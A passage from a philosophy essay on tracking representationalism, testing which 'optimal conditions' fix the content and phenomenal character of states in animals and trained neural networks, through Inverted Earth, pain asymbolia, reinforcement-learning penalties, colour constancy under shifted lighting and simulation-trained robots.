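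Bartlett objects that this explanation shows, at most, that the traveller wouldn't notice a change in character if there were one. It gives no reason to think there is one. Gilbert Harman invented Inverted Earth in 1982 to illustrate the claim that the same brain state can have a different character in different surroundings. Bartlett argues that the case should therefore make that claim plausible without help from the theory, but very few philosophers find it plausible. Bain is more sympathetic. Block's challenge was to explain how the traveller could be so wrong about her own experience, and Bain thinks a representationalist may answer by saying what would happen to her memory if representationalism were true.

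Macpherson's main objection to this view concerns frequent travel. In her thesis, a student called Morag works as a courier, taking philosophers on holiday to Inverted Earth. She wears inverting lenses only while there, and puts them in and takes them out on a shuttle decorated in grey. Suppose Morag's optimal conditions exclude the lenses on Earth and include them on Inverted Earth. On one trip she pictures the sky over Earth continuously from departure to arrival. At some point on the way, the content of this image must change from blue to yellow, and its character must change too, but she notices nothing.

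Tye's account of memory doesn't help here, because Morag fails to notice a change in an image that she has in mind the whole time. Experiments show that people can miss a gradual change of colour, or miss something surprising while they attend to something else. Macpherson replies that Morag's change is sudden and happens to the thing she is attending to. If we instead treat both planets as a single environment, B tracks neither blue nor yellow, so it represents neither, and it is hard to say what Morag's experience of the sky would be like on either planet.

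### The moment of change

Even a traveller who moves only once has to change from having blue experiences to having yellow ones, and Speaks asks how this could happen gradually. The obvious answer is that the experiences pass through the colours in between, so that the sky would look greenish for some years. But B normally has blue causes on Earth and yellow causes on Inverted Earth, and it never tracks green. The sky would look green without any state representing green, which would refute the theory. Bill Brewer has suggested that the colours fade to greys in the middle of the change and then return. Bain rejects this proposal because it doesn't make the change smooth.

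A sudden change avoids the in-between colours but creates another problem. Let Y be the state that yellow things caused on Earth. Suppose that at noon one day B switches from representing blue to representing yellow, and Y switches the other way. Just before noon, the traveller looks at a yellow wall. Because of her lenses she is in B, which still represents blue. Just after noon, she turns to a blue wall and goes into Y, which now represents blue. The represented colour is the same both times, but because her brain has gone from B to Y, she would report a striking change of colour, as she would on any other day. If she is right, the character of her experience has changed while the colour it represents has not, so character and content are not the same thing. If she is wrong, she only seems to notice a change, as Tye would have to say of the Swampman who reports a yellow wall flashing red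 and green.

Neither problem arises if the original conditions stay optimal, because the pairing of states with colours then never changes.

### Fixed and changing conditions for a trained network

Both views also apply to other systems. On the historical view, a formative period fixes a system's optimal conditions permanently, so a later change of surroundings can only create error. On the current view, the optimal conditions change with the system's present circumstances, so what is at first an error can become accurate if it lasts long enough.

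Engineers often freeze a network's weights when training ends, so the same input always produces the same activations afterward. Suppose the ripeness checker from the first section has a middle-layer state, R, that tracked red during training. The engineers freeze its weights and move it to a second plant, which packs an imaginary variety of tomato that ripens from red to green. The camera there is wired with its red and green signals swapped. The network therefore receives the same numbers as before, goes into R whenever a ripe green tomato passes, and sorts the crop perfectly.

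On the historical view, R still represents red, so the checker gets the colour of every tomato wrong for as long as it runs. If it had experiences, the green fruit would look red to it. On the current view, R eventually represents green, and the fruit would look green. But when R's content changes would depend entirely on how much recent use counts as current, and nothing about the network makes a week a better choice than a year. Block's traveller keeps learning, whereas nothing inside the checker differs between its first day at the plant and its thousandth.

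Frozen weights also rule out one basis for the current view. Shea's account allows feedback to give a state a new function, but no feedback changes these weights. Someone who thinks that R now represents green has to appeal to what usually causes R at the second plant, or to what the staff use the checker for. The staff may well keep the machine because it sorts green tomatoes correctly, and that is feedback of a kind, though it affects only their decision to keep it. (Further training at the second plant would be different, since it would add to the network's formative history.)

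Macpherson's objections about self-knowledge don't apply to a simple classifier, which has no beliefs about its own states and no memories of the first plant. Block's evidence that character stays the same is also unavailable, because it was a traveller's report of no difference between past and present. The remaining evidence is that the network's internal workings haven't changed, which supports sameness of character only for someone who already thinks that character depends on internal workings.

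But Morag's situation is ordinary for a network. A single copy on a server could receive photographs from both plants, alternating many times a second. If the current conditions are those of whichever plant sent the photograph, R switches between representing red and representing green just as often. If the current conditions include both plants, R tracks neither colour and represents neither. In that case, signing up the second plant would stop R from representing red, even when the photograph came from the first.

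The historical view has a strange result of its own. Suppose engineers train another network from scratch at the second plant, with the same starting weights and with photographs that yield the same numbers in the same order. It ends up with the same weights as the checker that moved there. The two could run side by side on the same camera signal, and R would represent green in one and red in the other. Anyone who accepts Bain's verdict on the two species already accepts that what an experience is like can depend on history in this way. The historical view also doesn't require a date when the content changes, which makes it the better choice for a network whose weights stay frozen.

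The training distribution fits the historical view. The intended deployment setting fits either view, depending on whether it means what the makers had in mind when they built the network or what its users want from it now. To apply idealized ecological conditions, we also have to decide which surroundings are normal. The swapped camera signals are a fault to remove if the first plant is normal, but just the way the camera there works if the second plant is normal.

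## Pain: what a state tracks when damage and harm go together

Two properties may always occur together under optimal conditions, even when everyone agrees what those conditions are. A state that covaries with one property then covaries with the other, and it is unclear which one the state represents. Pain raises this problem because the injuries animals evolved to detect were nearly always bad for them.

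Cutter and Tye, as Martinez quotes them, hold that a pain represents both that there is a bodily disturbance of a certain physiological type in a certain place, and that this disturbance is bad for the subject to some degree. The first part of this content is meant to explain the sensory side of pain, such as where it is and how large it feels, and the second part is meant to explain its unpleasantness. Cutter and Tye understand "bad for" as "apt to harm", and they say that something harms a system, very roughly, to the extent that it hinders the system from performing its functions.

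### Pain without unpleasantness

Some people feel pain but don't mind it, which is known as pain asymbolia. Kozuch (2018), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, describes patients with excruciating chronic pain whose surgeons removed the anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the brain. Afterwards, the patients said they still felt the pain but it no longer bothered them. Morphine can have a similar effect, lowering people's ratings of how unpleasant a pain is but not their ratings of its sensory qualities.

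Martinez imagines Fred, who has a serious injury and has taken morphine. Fred's pain represents the injury correctly, but it represents it as much less bad for him than it is. Martinez thinks that Cutter and Tye can explain this only if pain has two sets of optimal conditions, one for detecting the injury and one for detecting its badness, and Fred's state occurs in only the first. But pain evolved where cuts did harm, even though a surgeon's incision may now do good. Martinez concludes that a single set of conditions fixes both parts of the content, so the theory cannot explain how one is accurate while the other is not.

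This argument seems wrong to require two sets of conditions. A state can be accurate outside optimal conditions, so Fred's pain could represent the injury accurately and its badness inaccurately under a single set. There may also be two states involved. *The Real Trouble with Phenomenal Externalism* (Pautz 2014, in Brown's *Consciousness Inside and Out*) reviews evidence that the sensory intensity of pain depends on the primary somatosensory cortex and its unpleasantness on the anterior cingulate. Morphine might disturb only the state responsible for the unpleasantness.

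Having two states makes it harder to say what each one represents, though. Natural selection shaped both in surroundings where injury and harm went together, so each state covaries with both injury and harm. Covariation therefore can't explain why one state would represent the injury and the other its badness. The explanation has to come from the "because" clause in Tye's definition.

### What causes a particular pain

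Pautz's detector, described earlier, beeps at radioactive things only because they are red. This would be true even if its makers had built it because radioactive things are dangerous, and even if its design conditions required red things to be radioactive.

In the comments on Martinez's post, Pautz argues that pain works in the same way. Suppose a certain small lesion usually does an animal a little harm and causes F, a state that makes the animal mildly protective of the spot. One day dangerous bacteria are present, so the same lesion is likely to do serious harm, but F occurs as usual. F would also have occurred if the lesion had been harmless. The lesion therefore explains why F occurs on each occasion, and whether it is slightly harmful makes no difference.

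Pautz's other example is a fruit that always contains one chemical, C, and usually also contains a poison. A species evolves a taste system that responds to C by making the animal recoil. The poison explains why the species has this system, but C explains why a particular animal recoils from a particular fruit, because the animal would recoil from a harmless one too. Tye's definition concerns what explains particular occurrences of a state. If Pautz is right, F represents the lesion but not its badness, and Cutter and Tye lose their explanation of why pain is unpleasant.

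Martinez suggested a repair, which was to count conditions as optimal only if the occurrence of F in them helps explain why natural selection favoured F. The harmless fruit and the infected lesion would then fall outside optimal conditions. Pautz gave two answers:

- As with the detector, the comparison case need not be optimal. If we take an optimal case and remove only the harm, F still occurs.
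- The repair doesn't exclude the infected lesion, because protecting it still helps the animal to survive. F would then occur in optimal conditions with the wrong degree of harm.

Martinez accepted that the "because" clause creates this problem, and pointed out that Tye had earlier written only of states "causally correlating" with features under optimal conditions. But if such a correlation is enough, it is hard to see why the detector doesn't represent radioactivity as well as red.

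A theory based on biological function might do better, since it can appeal directly to why a system evolved. Pautz, in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, reports that Tye moved to a historical theory of this kind in 2012. Under such a theory, Swampman would have no experiences, a result Tye had earlier tried to avoid.

### Intense heat, damaged nerves and fitness

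Gray doubts that pain represents damage at all. If someone holds a candle under your forearm, it hurts before it burns you. The heat activates nociceptors, nerve endings that respond to stimuli more intense than ordinary touch or warmth. They are working as they should, even though there is no damage yet. Gray concludes that the pain represents the extreme intensity of the heat, and represents that intensity as bad for you.

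If the candle heats the arm for too long, it damages the nociceptors along with the skin, and the pain continues after the candle is gone. Gray compares this to seeing stars or hearing a ringing in the ears, which people don't regard as perceptions of their damaged eyes or ears. Damage to the body is thus a departure from optimal conditions for detecting anything. The continuing pain misrepresents something intense as still acting on the arm. You can infer the burn from the pain, but the pain doesn't represent it.

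According to Gray, the pain of a sprained ankle is accurate. The injury makes the nociceptors more sensitive, so it hurts to put ordinary weight on the foot, and ordinary weight is bad for a sprained ankle.

It isn't obvious that the burn and the ankle should be treated differently. If optimal conditions are idealized ones, with every sensor intact and normally adjusted, neither case counts as optimal. But if they are the conditions that pain evolved in, both might count, because animals have always had injuries, and a pain system that worked only in healthy bodies would not be much use. Gray considers whether natural selection made damage to nociceptors a way of representing damage to the body, and replies that we could learn of the damage by inference instead. That reply is plausible for people but less plausible for animals such as lizards.

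Kozuch agrees that the unpleasantness of pain represents something, but doesn't think it represents aptness to harm. Being left out of a group can feel terrible without damaging the body, and seeing one's child badly hurt is no direct threat to one's own body. An orgasm is intensely pleasant but has only modest health benefits. These events all matter to survival and reproduction. Kozuch proposes that affect, the pleasant or unpleasant side of an experience, represents the average effect of a type of event on Darwinian fitness, which is roughly an individual's prospects of passing on its genes.

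The argument relies on affect motivating behavior. Animals pursue what feels good and avoid what feels bad, so an animal that enjoyed injuries would seek them out. An animal that found scratches agonizing would also do badly, because it might refuse to crawl through a thicket to reach urgently needed food. Selection therefore favors affect that matches the average fitness effects of events in both direction and strength.

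If we use averages, an animal's disgust at Pautz's fruit would be accurate even when the fruit is harmless, because that type of fruit is bad to eat on average. But the average effect of eating such fruit doesn't cause the animal to recoil from this one. The general version of the tracking theory that Kozuch uses requires only covariation, though Kozuch notes that tracking theories typically include a causal clause too. If we restore that clause, Pautz's objection seems to apply to fitness as it does to harm.

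Kozuch also infers too quickly from selective pressure that affect would covary with fitness effects if the environment were stable and nothing malfunctioned. A poorly designed system can work exactly as it evolved to and still produce too much or too little pain, and Kozuch accepts that natural selection often misses the best design because the intermediate steps would bring no advantage.

### Taste, smell and the intensity of pain

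Pautz's 2014 chapter also objects more broadly that the character of experience follows what happens in the brain more closely than it follows the properties that the brain tracks. For example, aspartame is sweet, but a compound that differs from it only in the orientation of two hydrogen atoms is extremely bitter. Conversely, bitter substances come from at least 19 chemical families. Smell is just as irregular. One form of the molecule carvone smells of spearmint and its mirror image smells of caraway. People describe the smell of thioterpineol as tropical fruit at a low concentration, grapefruit at a higher one and a stench at a still higher one.

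The intensity of pain doesn't match the stimulus in any simple way. In Donald Price's experiments, people judged heat at 49.8 °C to be about twice as painful as heat at 47 °C. Pautz's *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* makes a similar point about colour. Blue looks more like purple than like green, but the type of surface reflectance we see as blue is, if anything, more like the type we see as green.

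Brain activity fits these experiences better. In a 2009 experiment that Pautz describes, Howard and colleagues scanned the brains of people smelling chemicals with very different structures. Chemicals that smelled alike, whether minty, woody or citrus, produced similar patterns of activity in the posterior piriform cortex, part of the smell system. For heat pain, the firing rates of certain neurons in the monkey somatosensory cortex roughly double between 47 and 50 °C, much as people's pain ratings do.

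This evidence is indirect. Several of the studies compare human reports with activity in the brains of rats, hamsters or monkeys. The reports also come from the brain, so we might expect them to match later brain activity better than the stimulus, whichever theory is true. Pautz therefore uses the findings to support a judgement about imaginary cases.

In one of these cases, Yuck and Yum belong to species that evolved separately, and both eat the same kind of berry. It is poisonous to Yuck's species and an important food for Yum's. Their taste systems track the same chemical property of the berry. But in Yuck, the berry causes brain activity similar to his response to bitter things, and he vomits. In Yum, it causes activity similar to his response to bananas, and he wants more. Pautz thinks that the berry almost certainly tastes different to them. A tracking theory implies that it tastes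 the same, because both brains represent the same property. Choosing different optimal conditions wouldn't change this implication, since Pautz stipulates that the two track the same property in whatever conditions matter.

Drawing on Cutter and Tye's account of badness, one might reply that Yuck's and Yum's experiences represent the berry as having different values, since it is bad for Yuck and good for Yum. In *A Simple View of Consciousness*, Pautz blocks this reply by supposing that the berry's effects on health come from a second chemical, which doesn't affect either animal's taste system. The animals' reactions to the berry then aren't caused by its being good or bad for them.

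In Pautz's corresponding case for pain, the same temperatures are equally dangerous for two subjects, Mild and Severe. As the temperature rises, Severe's neurons fire much faster than Mild's, and Severe reports much stronger pain. Since the danger is the same, a difference in badness can't explain why their pains differ. Even if the danger did differ, that would explain a difference in unpleasantness, not the difference in sensory intensity that Pautz is asking about.

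*Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)*, on the Brains blog, offers another reply: Pautz's objection refutes, at most, theories on which content depends only on what causes a state. On theories such as Millikan's, content also depends on the behaviour the state leads to, and Yuck and Yum behave very differently. Pautz stipulates that the two are also alike in whatever relations Millikan's theory requires, but it is doubtful that they could be, given how differently they behave. Even if it succeeds, this reply doesn't rescue Tye's definition, which mentions only the causes of a state.

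The same disagreement could arise about artificial networks. Two networks that start from different random weights might track the same properties of photographs but differ in which properties they represent with similar patterns of activation. On Tye's definition, any experiences they had would be the same in these respects, but if Pautz is right about Yuck and Yum, those experiences might differ.

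### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Cutter and Tye, Gray, and Kozuch all write about animals, so applying their proposals to artificial agents is an inference. The obvious place to try this is reinforcement learning, where a training program gives a network a number, called a reward, after each action. The program adjusts the network's weights to make actions that lead to higher total rewards more likely. A negative reward is called a penalty.

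Suppose engineers train a network to control a warehouse robot in a simulation. The program gives it a reward of −10 whenever the robot hits a shelf, and no other penalties. The network develops a state, K, that occurs when the robot hits a shelf and makes it back away. In training, K coincides with both the collision and the penalty. (Sets of training photographs often contain pairs of features that go together in the same way.)

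The "because" clause distinguishes the collision from the penalty. In a common arrangement, the reward goes to the training program and is not one of the network's inputs. K would therefore still occur at the next collision if the engineers removed the penalty, and a penalty imposed at random would not produce K. So K tracks the collision, just as Pautz's detector tracks red. The penalty helps explain why the network acquired K, but not why K occurs on a particular occasion.

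Some other quantities in reinforcement learning are more closely connected to the penalty. Many systems learn an estimate, V(s), of the total reward to expect from a situation s onwards. They improve the estimate by calculating an error:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here r is the reward the system has just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Suppose that the system receives a penalty of −10 and V(s′) is 0. If the system didn't expect the penalty, V(s) is 0 and δ is −10. If it fully expected the penalty, V(s) is −10 and δ is 0. The penalty directly affects δ, but δ is negative only when things go worse than expected, so a negative δ fails the "if and only if" clause as a representation of the penalty. The training program also normally stops calculating δ once the weights are frozen.

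V resembles affect as Kozuch describes it. Training pushes V towards the average reward that follows each kind of situation in the training distribution, much as natural selection is supposed to push affect towards average fitness effects. Once the robot is working in a real warehouse, it may receive no rewards. So if the optimal conditions are those of the intended deployment setting, V can't represent future reward.

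On Cutter and Tye's account, even a state that represented the penalty would be unpleasant only if it also represented the penalty as bad for the robot. A collision makes it harder for the robot to move boxes, which is its function. A penalty is a number that leads the program to change the weights, usually making the robot better at its job. So the collision is more plausibly harmful than the penalty. But K would also occur if the robot bumped harmlessly into a padded shelf, so by Pautz's reasoning K represents the collision without representing it as bad. If the robot had experiences, K might be like a pain that doesn't bother it.

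But the same reasoning implies that human pain doesn't represent badness either and so, on Cutter and Tye's theory, isn't unpleasant. To avoid this, they could loosen the "because" clause so that what explains why a system evolved can contribute to its content. But the penalty explains why the robot learned to avoid collisions, much as harm explains why animals evolved pain. So a clause loose enough to imply that human pain is unpleasant might imply that K is unpleasant too.

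## A camera trained under one light and used under another

People can agree about the optimal conditions for pain and still disagree about what a state represents, but for a trained network, the choice of conditions alone can change the answer. A hypothetical numerical example shows by how much.

A fruit-sorting network gets its pictures from a camera that records each fruit's hue as an angle on the colour wheel, where 0 degrees is red, 30 is orange and 60 is yellow. The fruit's skin has a surface hue on the same scale, which stays the same whatever the light. Coloured lamps shift the recorded hue by a fixed amount:

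$$\text{recorded hue} = \text{surface hue} + \text{shift}$$

One of the network's states, S, occurs when and only when the recorded hue is between 25 and 35 degrees. The light shifts the recorded hue by −10 degrees in the studio where the engineers took the training photographs, and by +10 degrees in the packing house where they intend to use the network. Neutral daylight, which we can take as the light in idealized ecological conditions, does not shift it. Real lamps alter colours in more complicated ways than this.

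Subtracting the shift from the recorded hue gives the surface hue. In the studio, for example, the shift is −10 and S occurs when the recorded hue is between 25 and 35, so the surface hue is between 35 and 45.

| Optimal conditions | Shift | Surface hues that S tracks | S when a fruit of surface hue 20 is in the packing house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | −10 | 35 to 45 (yellowish orange) | Mistaken |
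| Intended deployment setting | +10 | 15 to 25 (reddish orange) | Accurate |
| Idealized ecological conditions | 0 | 25 to 35 (orange) | Mistaken |

Tye's "because" clause holds in every row. If we keep the lamps fixed and replace the fruit with one whose hue is outside the band, S no longer occurs, so the fruit's hue explains why S occurs. The lamps contribute too, but they don't vary within any one set of conditions, so they can't explain why S occurs with one fruit and not another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a similar example. The height of a mercury column depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. If we kept a single orange in front of the camera and varied the lamps, S would track the lamps.

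When a fruit of surface hue 20 is in the packing house, the camera records 30, so S occurs. If the network had experiences, the fruit would look yellowish orange to it if the training distribution supplies the optimal conditions, reddish orange if the packing house does, and plain orange if daylight does. Tracking representationalism thus assigns three different phenomenal characters to one physical state, depending on which conditions we call optimal. Inspecting the network more closely wouldn't help us choose, because everything inside it is the same under all three descriptions.

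The example also shows that a list of training inputs is not enough to determine a representation's content. A recorded hue of 30 was common in training, where it came from fruit with a surface hue of 40. The input from the packing-house fruit is therefore within the training distribution, and only the combination of fruit and lamps is new. The training distribution contains information about surface hue only if it includes the situations that produced the inputs as well as the inputs.

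Suppose the engineers labelled fruit of surface hue 35 to 45 as fruit to keep, so that S makes the network keep a fruit. Block's traveller had lenses that cancelled the change in her surroundings, but nothing cancels the effect of the lamps in the packing house, so the network keeps the wrong fruit there. If the optimal conditions are those of the packing house, S represents the colour of each of these fruits correctly, and the mistake comes afterwards, when the network keeps them. If the optimal conditions are those of training, S itself misrepresents the colour. The second description seems more natural for a camera system that nobody has recalibrated.

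Jerry Fodor raised the general problem in 1984. If a state means "dog" because only dogs cause it in good light, we need a reason not to say that it means "dog or fox" in poor light, where both animals cause it. Cutter and Tye would single out the good light by appealing to design, but the sorter's design includes both the studio where it was trained and the packing house where its makers meant it to be used.

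### Training under mixed light

Suppose the engineers had instead taken equal numbers of training photographs in the studio, in the packing house and in daylight, and S still depended on recorded hue alone. A fruit of surface hue 20 would then cause S in the packing house but not in the studio, where its recorded hue would be 10, or in daylight, where it would be 20. A fruit of surface hue 40 would cause S only in the studio, and one of surface hue 30 only in daylight.

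No band of surface hues satisfies Tye's definition across this mixture. S occurs only with fruits whose surface hue is between 15 and 45, so the "only if" half of the definition holds for that range. But each hue in the range causes S under only one of the three lights, so the "if" half fails, as it does for any narrower band. S tracks only a recorded hue between 25 and 35.

Recorded hue is a poor candidate for the content of a colour experience because it is a property of the camera's signal, and S could hardly ever misrepresent it. It was already a candidate under the single studio light, where S tracked recorded hue and surface hue equally well, but there one could follow Gray and prefer the more distant cause. Under mixed light, surface hue is no longer a suitable distant cause. The nearest substitute is the hue of the light reaching the lens, and if S represents that, it gives the network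 no reliable information about the fruit.

Training on mixed light would probably change S, however. If the labels depend on surface hue, a state that doesn't adjust for the lamps produces many errors, and each error changes the weights. Whether the network can do better depends on what else is in the picture. Suppose every photograph includes a card of surface hue 100. The camera records the card at 90 in the studio, 110 in the packing house and 100 in daylight, so the shift is the card's recorded hue minus 100. The network can subtract this shift from the fruit's recorded hue and develop a new state, T, that occurs when the corrected hue is between 25 and 35. T tracks surface hues of 25 to 35 under all three lights, so the three candidates for optimal conditions now give the same result.

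Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, found something similar in real networks. They used graphics software to render objects floating in a room with six coloured patches on the back wall, and trained networks to identify which of 1,600 standard colour samples covered the object. They trained some networks under a single daylight and others under a wide range of natural lights, then tested both kinds under four new lights. Median accuracy across colours and lights was 0% for the networks trained under one light and 80% for those trained under many.

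The networks' success depended on the rest of the scene. Median accuracy fell to 40% when the researchers removed the coloured patches, and to 0 when they pasted the object into a room lit by a different light. Removing the background reduced accuracy to about that of networks trained under one light. So varied training can produce a state that tracks surface colour, but only where the surroundings give evidence about the light. In the fruit example, a separate lamp over the fruit would have the same effect as the pasted background. If the packing-house lamp lit a fruit of surface hue 20 and daylight lit the card, the corrected hue would be 30, and T would occur mistakenly whichever candidate we chose.

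### Replacing "if and only if" with a probability

Even the better networks in this experiment named the exact colour sample only 76% of the time on new pictures with the same range of lights as in training. Tye's definition allows no mistakes in optimal conditions. So if the training distribution supplies those conditions, a state that leads such a network to name a particular sample doesn't represent that sample. A coarser content, which covers a sample and its immediate neighbours, comes closer to meeting the definition. Under the four new lights, the networks' median rate of choosing the right sample or an immediate neighbour was 100%, though the rate was lower for some colours.

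An obvious remedy is to loosen the definition. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examine theories that explain the content of perceptual beliefs by probabilities. We can adapt their approach to S by replacing "if and only if" with two requirements, where h is a surface hue, B is a band of hues and t is a threshold:

$$\Pr(h \in B \mid S) \ge t \quad \text{and} \quad \Pr(S \mid h \in B) \ge t$$

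The first requirement is that the fruit's hue is usually in the band when S occurs, and the second is that S usually occurs when the hue is in the band. Setting t to 1 gives roughly Tye's original clause.

Suppose that 96% of the training photographs come from the studio, 2% from the packing house and 2% from daylight, and that all surface hues from 0 to 60 are equally common under each light. For the band from 35 to 45, both probabilities are 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, S represents surface hues of 35 to 45, and it is mistaken in the few cases where another hue causes it. The threshold improves on the strict definition, under which a few odd photographs would leave S with no content about surfaces. It also makes content depend partly on the frequencies in the training distribution, which the strict definition ignores.

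Loosening the definition helps very little, though, when the three lights are equally common. Every hue from 15 to 45 then causes S a third of the time, so no band passes if the threshold is above one third.

The choice of threshold is also arbitrary. Roche and Sober ask why anyone should set it at 0.95 rather than 0.949. This vagueness might be tolerable in a theory of belief, but on Tye's theory the threshold determines what an experience is like. If the studio's share of the photographs dropped from 96% to 94%, no band of surface hues would reach 0.95, and the network's experience would no longer include the yellowish orange. The change in the photographs need not alter any weight that S depends on.

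A threshold can also allow too many contents. The band from 34.9 to 45 passes at 0.95, as does the band from 35 to 44.9. If content is character, S would have several slightly different characters at once. Choosing the content with the highest probabilities would select recorded hue, for which both probabilities are 1. Roche and Sober find the same difficulty in eight basic probabilistic theories and 240 combinations of them. None can both allow for error and choose the external object over the steps between it and the state. Tye's theory adds a "because" clause to the probabilities, but the clause doesn't exclude recorded hue, which also causes S.

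Applying the probabilities to the other candidates requires frequencies that may not exist. Engineers can count training photographs, but they may never have decided how often each kind of fruit should turn up in the packing house. An idealized setting has no frequencies until someone stipulates them.

In 1981 Dretske proposed a theory of thought in which the probabilities apply only to a learning period. A state acquires its content while a teacher ensures that only dogs cause it, and if a fox later causes the state, the state is mistaken. Fodor objected that there is no clear point at which learning ends, which is less of a problem for a network whose weights the engineers freeze on a particular day. He also objected that a fox would have caused the state even on the last day of learning, had one walked past, which suggests that the content is "dog or fox". This objection still applies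 to the network. A fruit of surface hue 20 would have caused S on the last day of training, had the engineers photographed it under the packing-house lamps. One can reply that they took no such photograph, and that its label would have counted against S if they had. But that label depends on what the engineers wanted the network to detect, and Fodor complained that the theory relies on the teacher's intentions.

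### Robots that learn in a simulator

Collecting examples with a real robot is slow and expensive, so many engineers now train the robot's network on pictures from a simulator and vary the lights, textures and camera positions at random. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of this technique, called domain randomization, in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*.

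Tobin and colleagues trained networks on simulated pictures to locate simple objects, such as a cone or a cube, on a table. They did not try to make the pictures realistic, and gave each surface a random colour, gradient or checker pattern. On 480 photographs of a real table, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres in simulation. Using two of the networks, a real robot picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. The researchers expected that the networks would first need training on real photographs, but with enough simulated pictures, networks that started from random weights, and so had never processed a real photograph before the test, did nearly as well.

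More recent systems handle harder tasks. In *SimScale*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a pot on a cooktop, hang a mug on a stand and put a charger away in a drawer. For each task, a person demonstrated the movements once in simulation. AI agents then wrote programs that generated many differently shaped pots, mugs and chargers, and adapted the demonstration to each. The simulator varied the lighting, textures and colours. None of the robot data came from the real world. With 10 sets of simulated objects and 1,000 recorded movements per task, the robot's average score with real objects was 57.6%. With 160 sets and 16,000 movements, it scored over 96% on all three tasks.

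One of the two designs that Dai and colleagues used starts from DINOv3, a vision network that had already learned from a huge collection of real images, so it was not trained entirely in simulation. Similarly, *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained robots on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations but froze the image-processing part of the network, so that it would keep what it had learned from ordinary pictures and not adapt to quirks of the simulator. The robot succeeded in 79.2% of real pick-and-place trials, against 39.2% for a leading system trained on real robot data. On the training-distribution view, the frozen part's states would get their contents from photographs, while states that developed later would get theirs from the simulator. The detectors that Tobin and colleagues trained from random weights are a cleaner test, because they had no earlier training on real images.

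Variation in training matters most when it affects what the robot has to track. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, varied one factor at a time and ran over 10,000 real trials. When the task was to press a bell, the robot succeeded 2.7% of the time with no variation in training, 12.3% with varied lighting, 36.9% with varied table height and 49.7% with every factor varied. The factors ranked in a broadly similar order in the other tasks. Even with every factor varied, the robot hit a block with a hammer only 11.5% of the time.

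Jin and colleagues describe the aim as making the simulated range so broad that real pictures are a special case within it. If engineers achieved this, real pictures would fall within the training distribution, and two of the candidates for optimal conditions would overlap, but only as far as the pictures are concerned. A real mug and a simulated one might produce the same pixel values, as two different fruits produced the same recorded hue, but the causes of those values would still be very different.

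### Whether simulated red can be a content

Suppose a robot's network starts from random weights and learns to pick out red mugs entirely in a simulator with varied lighting. It develops a state, R, that occurs when a simulated red mug is in view. R then tracks real red mugs equally well. What does R represent?

Berger notes in *A Defense of Holistic Representationalism* that Tye identifies colours with ways surfaces reflect light. Nothing in the simulator reflects light. The computer calculates pixel values from a few stored numbers for the mug's material and the lamps. If Tye is right about colours, no red thing was present in training, although R occurred thousands of times. On a strict reading, then, the training distribution can't make R represent red.

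R might instead represent something about the stored numbers, since R tracked them in training and they caused it. But a real mug has no stored numbers, so R would be mistaken about every real mug that the robot correctly picks up. It is also hard to say what an experience with this content would be like.

Chalmers's work on virtual reality suggests a more appealing description of what R tracked. In *The Virtual and the Real* (2018), he argues that virtual objects are real digital objects and that perceiving them need not involve illusion. Declos, in *Virtual Properties* (2024), explains how this works for colour. The data behind a virtual apple are "virtually red", meaning that they produce reddish experiences in normal conditions for virtual reality, though the data themselves are not red. Chalmers has human users in mind, but Beisbart argues in *Virtual Realism* that the view, if sound,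 should also cover the objects in scientific simulations, such as simulated galaxies. A robot's training simulator seems no different in this respect.

A tracking theorist can't use this definition of virtual red, because it would make the theory circular in the way Macpherson described for ordinary red. The robot also has no human user to have the reddish experience.

Declos mentions that virtual properties can also be defined by what they do in the virtual world. Chalmers, for instance, suggests that virtual solidity is resistance to virtual penetration. Virtual red could then be whatever determines how much of each kind of simulated light a simulated surface sends to the simulated camera. This definition doesn't involve experience, so R could represent virtual red. But Declos treats virtual red and ordinary red as different properties. If so, two robots with identical weights, one trained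 on simulated mugs and one on real ones, would have different contents and therefore different experiences, if they had any.

The theorist could avoid this result by saying that R represents the role that the two properties share. A real surface and a simulated one each have something that determines how the light falling on them affects the picture. R would track that common feature in both the simulator and the kitchen, and would be accurate in both. This seems the best option for someone who wants training to fix the content. But red would then be a role that both reflectance and stored numbers fill, which is more abstract than the type of surface reflectance Tye takes it to be.

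Shape is harder to treat in this way. Declos reports an objection from Alissa Ney, who thinks that a thing is round because of its geometry, not its effect on anybody. A computer can simulate a round mug without anything in its memory being round. Chalmers replies that we can define space, too, by its role, as whatever mediates motion and interaction. Whether he is right matters for the detectors that Tobin and colleagues built, which relied on the shape and size of their targets because colour varied at random. If simulated shapes aren't shapes, then on the training-distribution view these detectors don't represent shapes, even when a robot uses them to pick up a real cone.

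If the intended deployment setting supplies the optimal conditions, R represents red. The makers mean the robot to work in a kitchen, where R occurs when a red mug is in view and because the mug is red. The simulator helps to explain how the robot acquired R but does not affect what R represents. If another company used the same weights to control a video game character, however, R would represent simulated red.

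To apply idealized ecological conditions, we have to decide what such a robot's normal surroundings are. They might be the simulator, since all its training examples came from there, or the room where someone switches the robot on. The room is its first surroundings in any ordinary sense, because a network like the one Dai and colleagues trained learns by copying recorded movements and never acts in the simulator while it is learning. With good light and a clean lens in that room, R tracks the red of real mugs.

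## Image classifiers that rely on the wrong cue

Image classifiers often rely on a cue other than the one their makers had in mind. Training lowers the loss, and the loss doesn't depend on which cue led to a right answer. Suppose that every cat in a set of training photographs is lying on a sofa, and that no other photograph contains a sofa. A network that detects sofas will then have as low a loss as one that detects cats. Their answers will differ only on photographs that show a cat without a sofa or a sofa without a cat, such as a cat in a garden or a dog on a sofa.

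### Texture and shape

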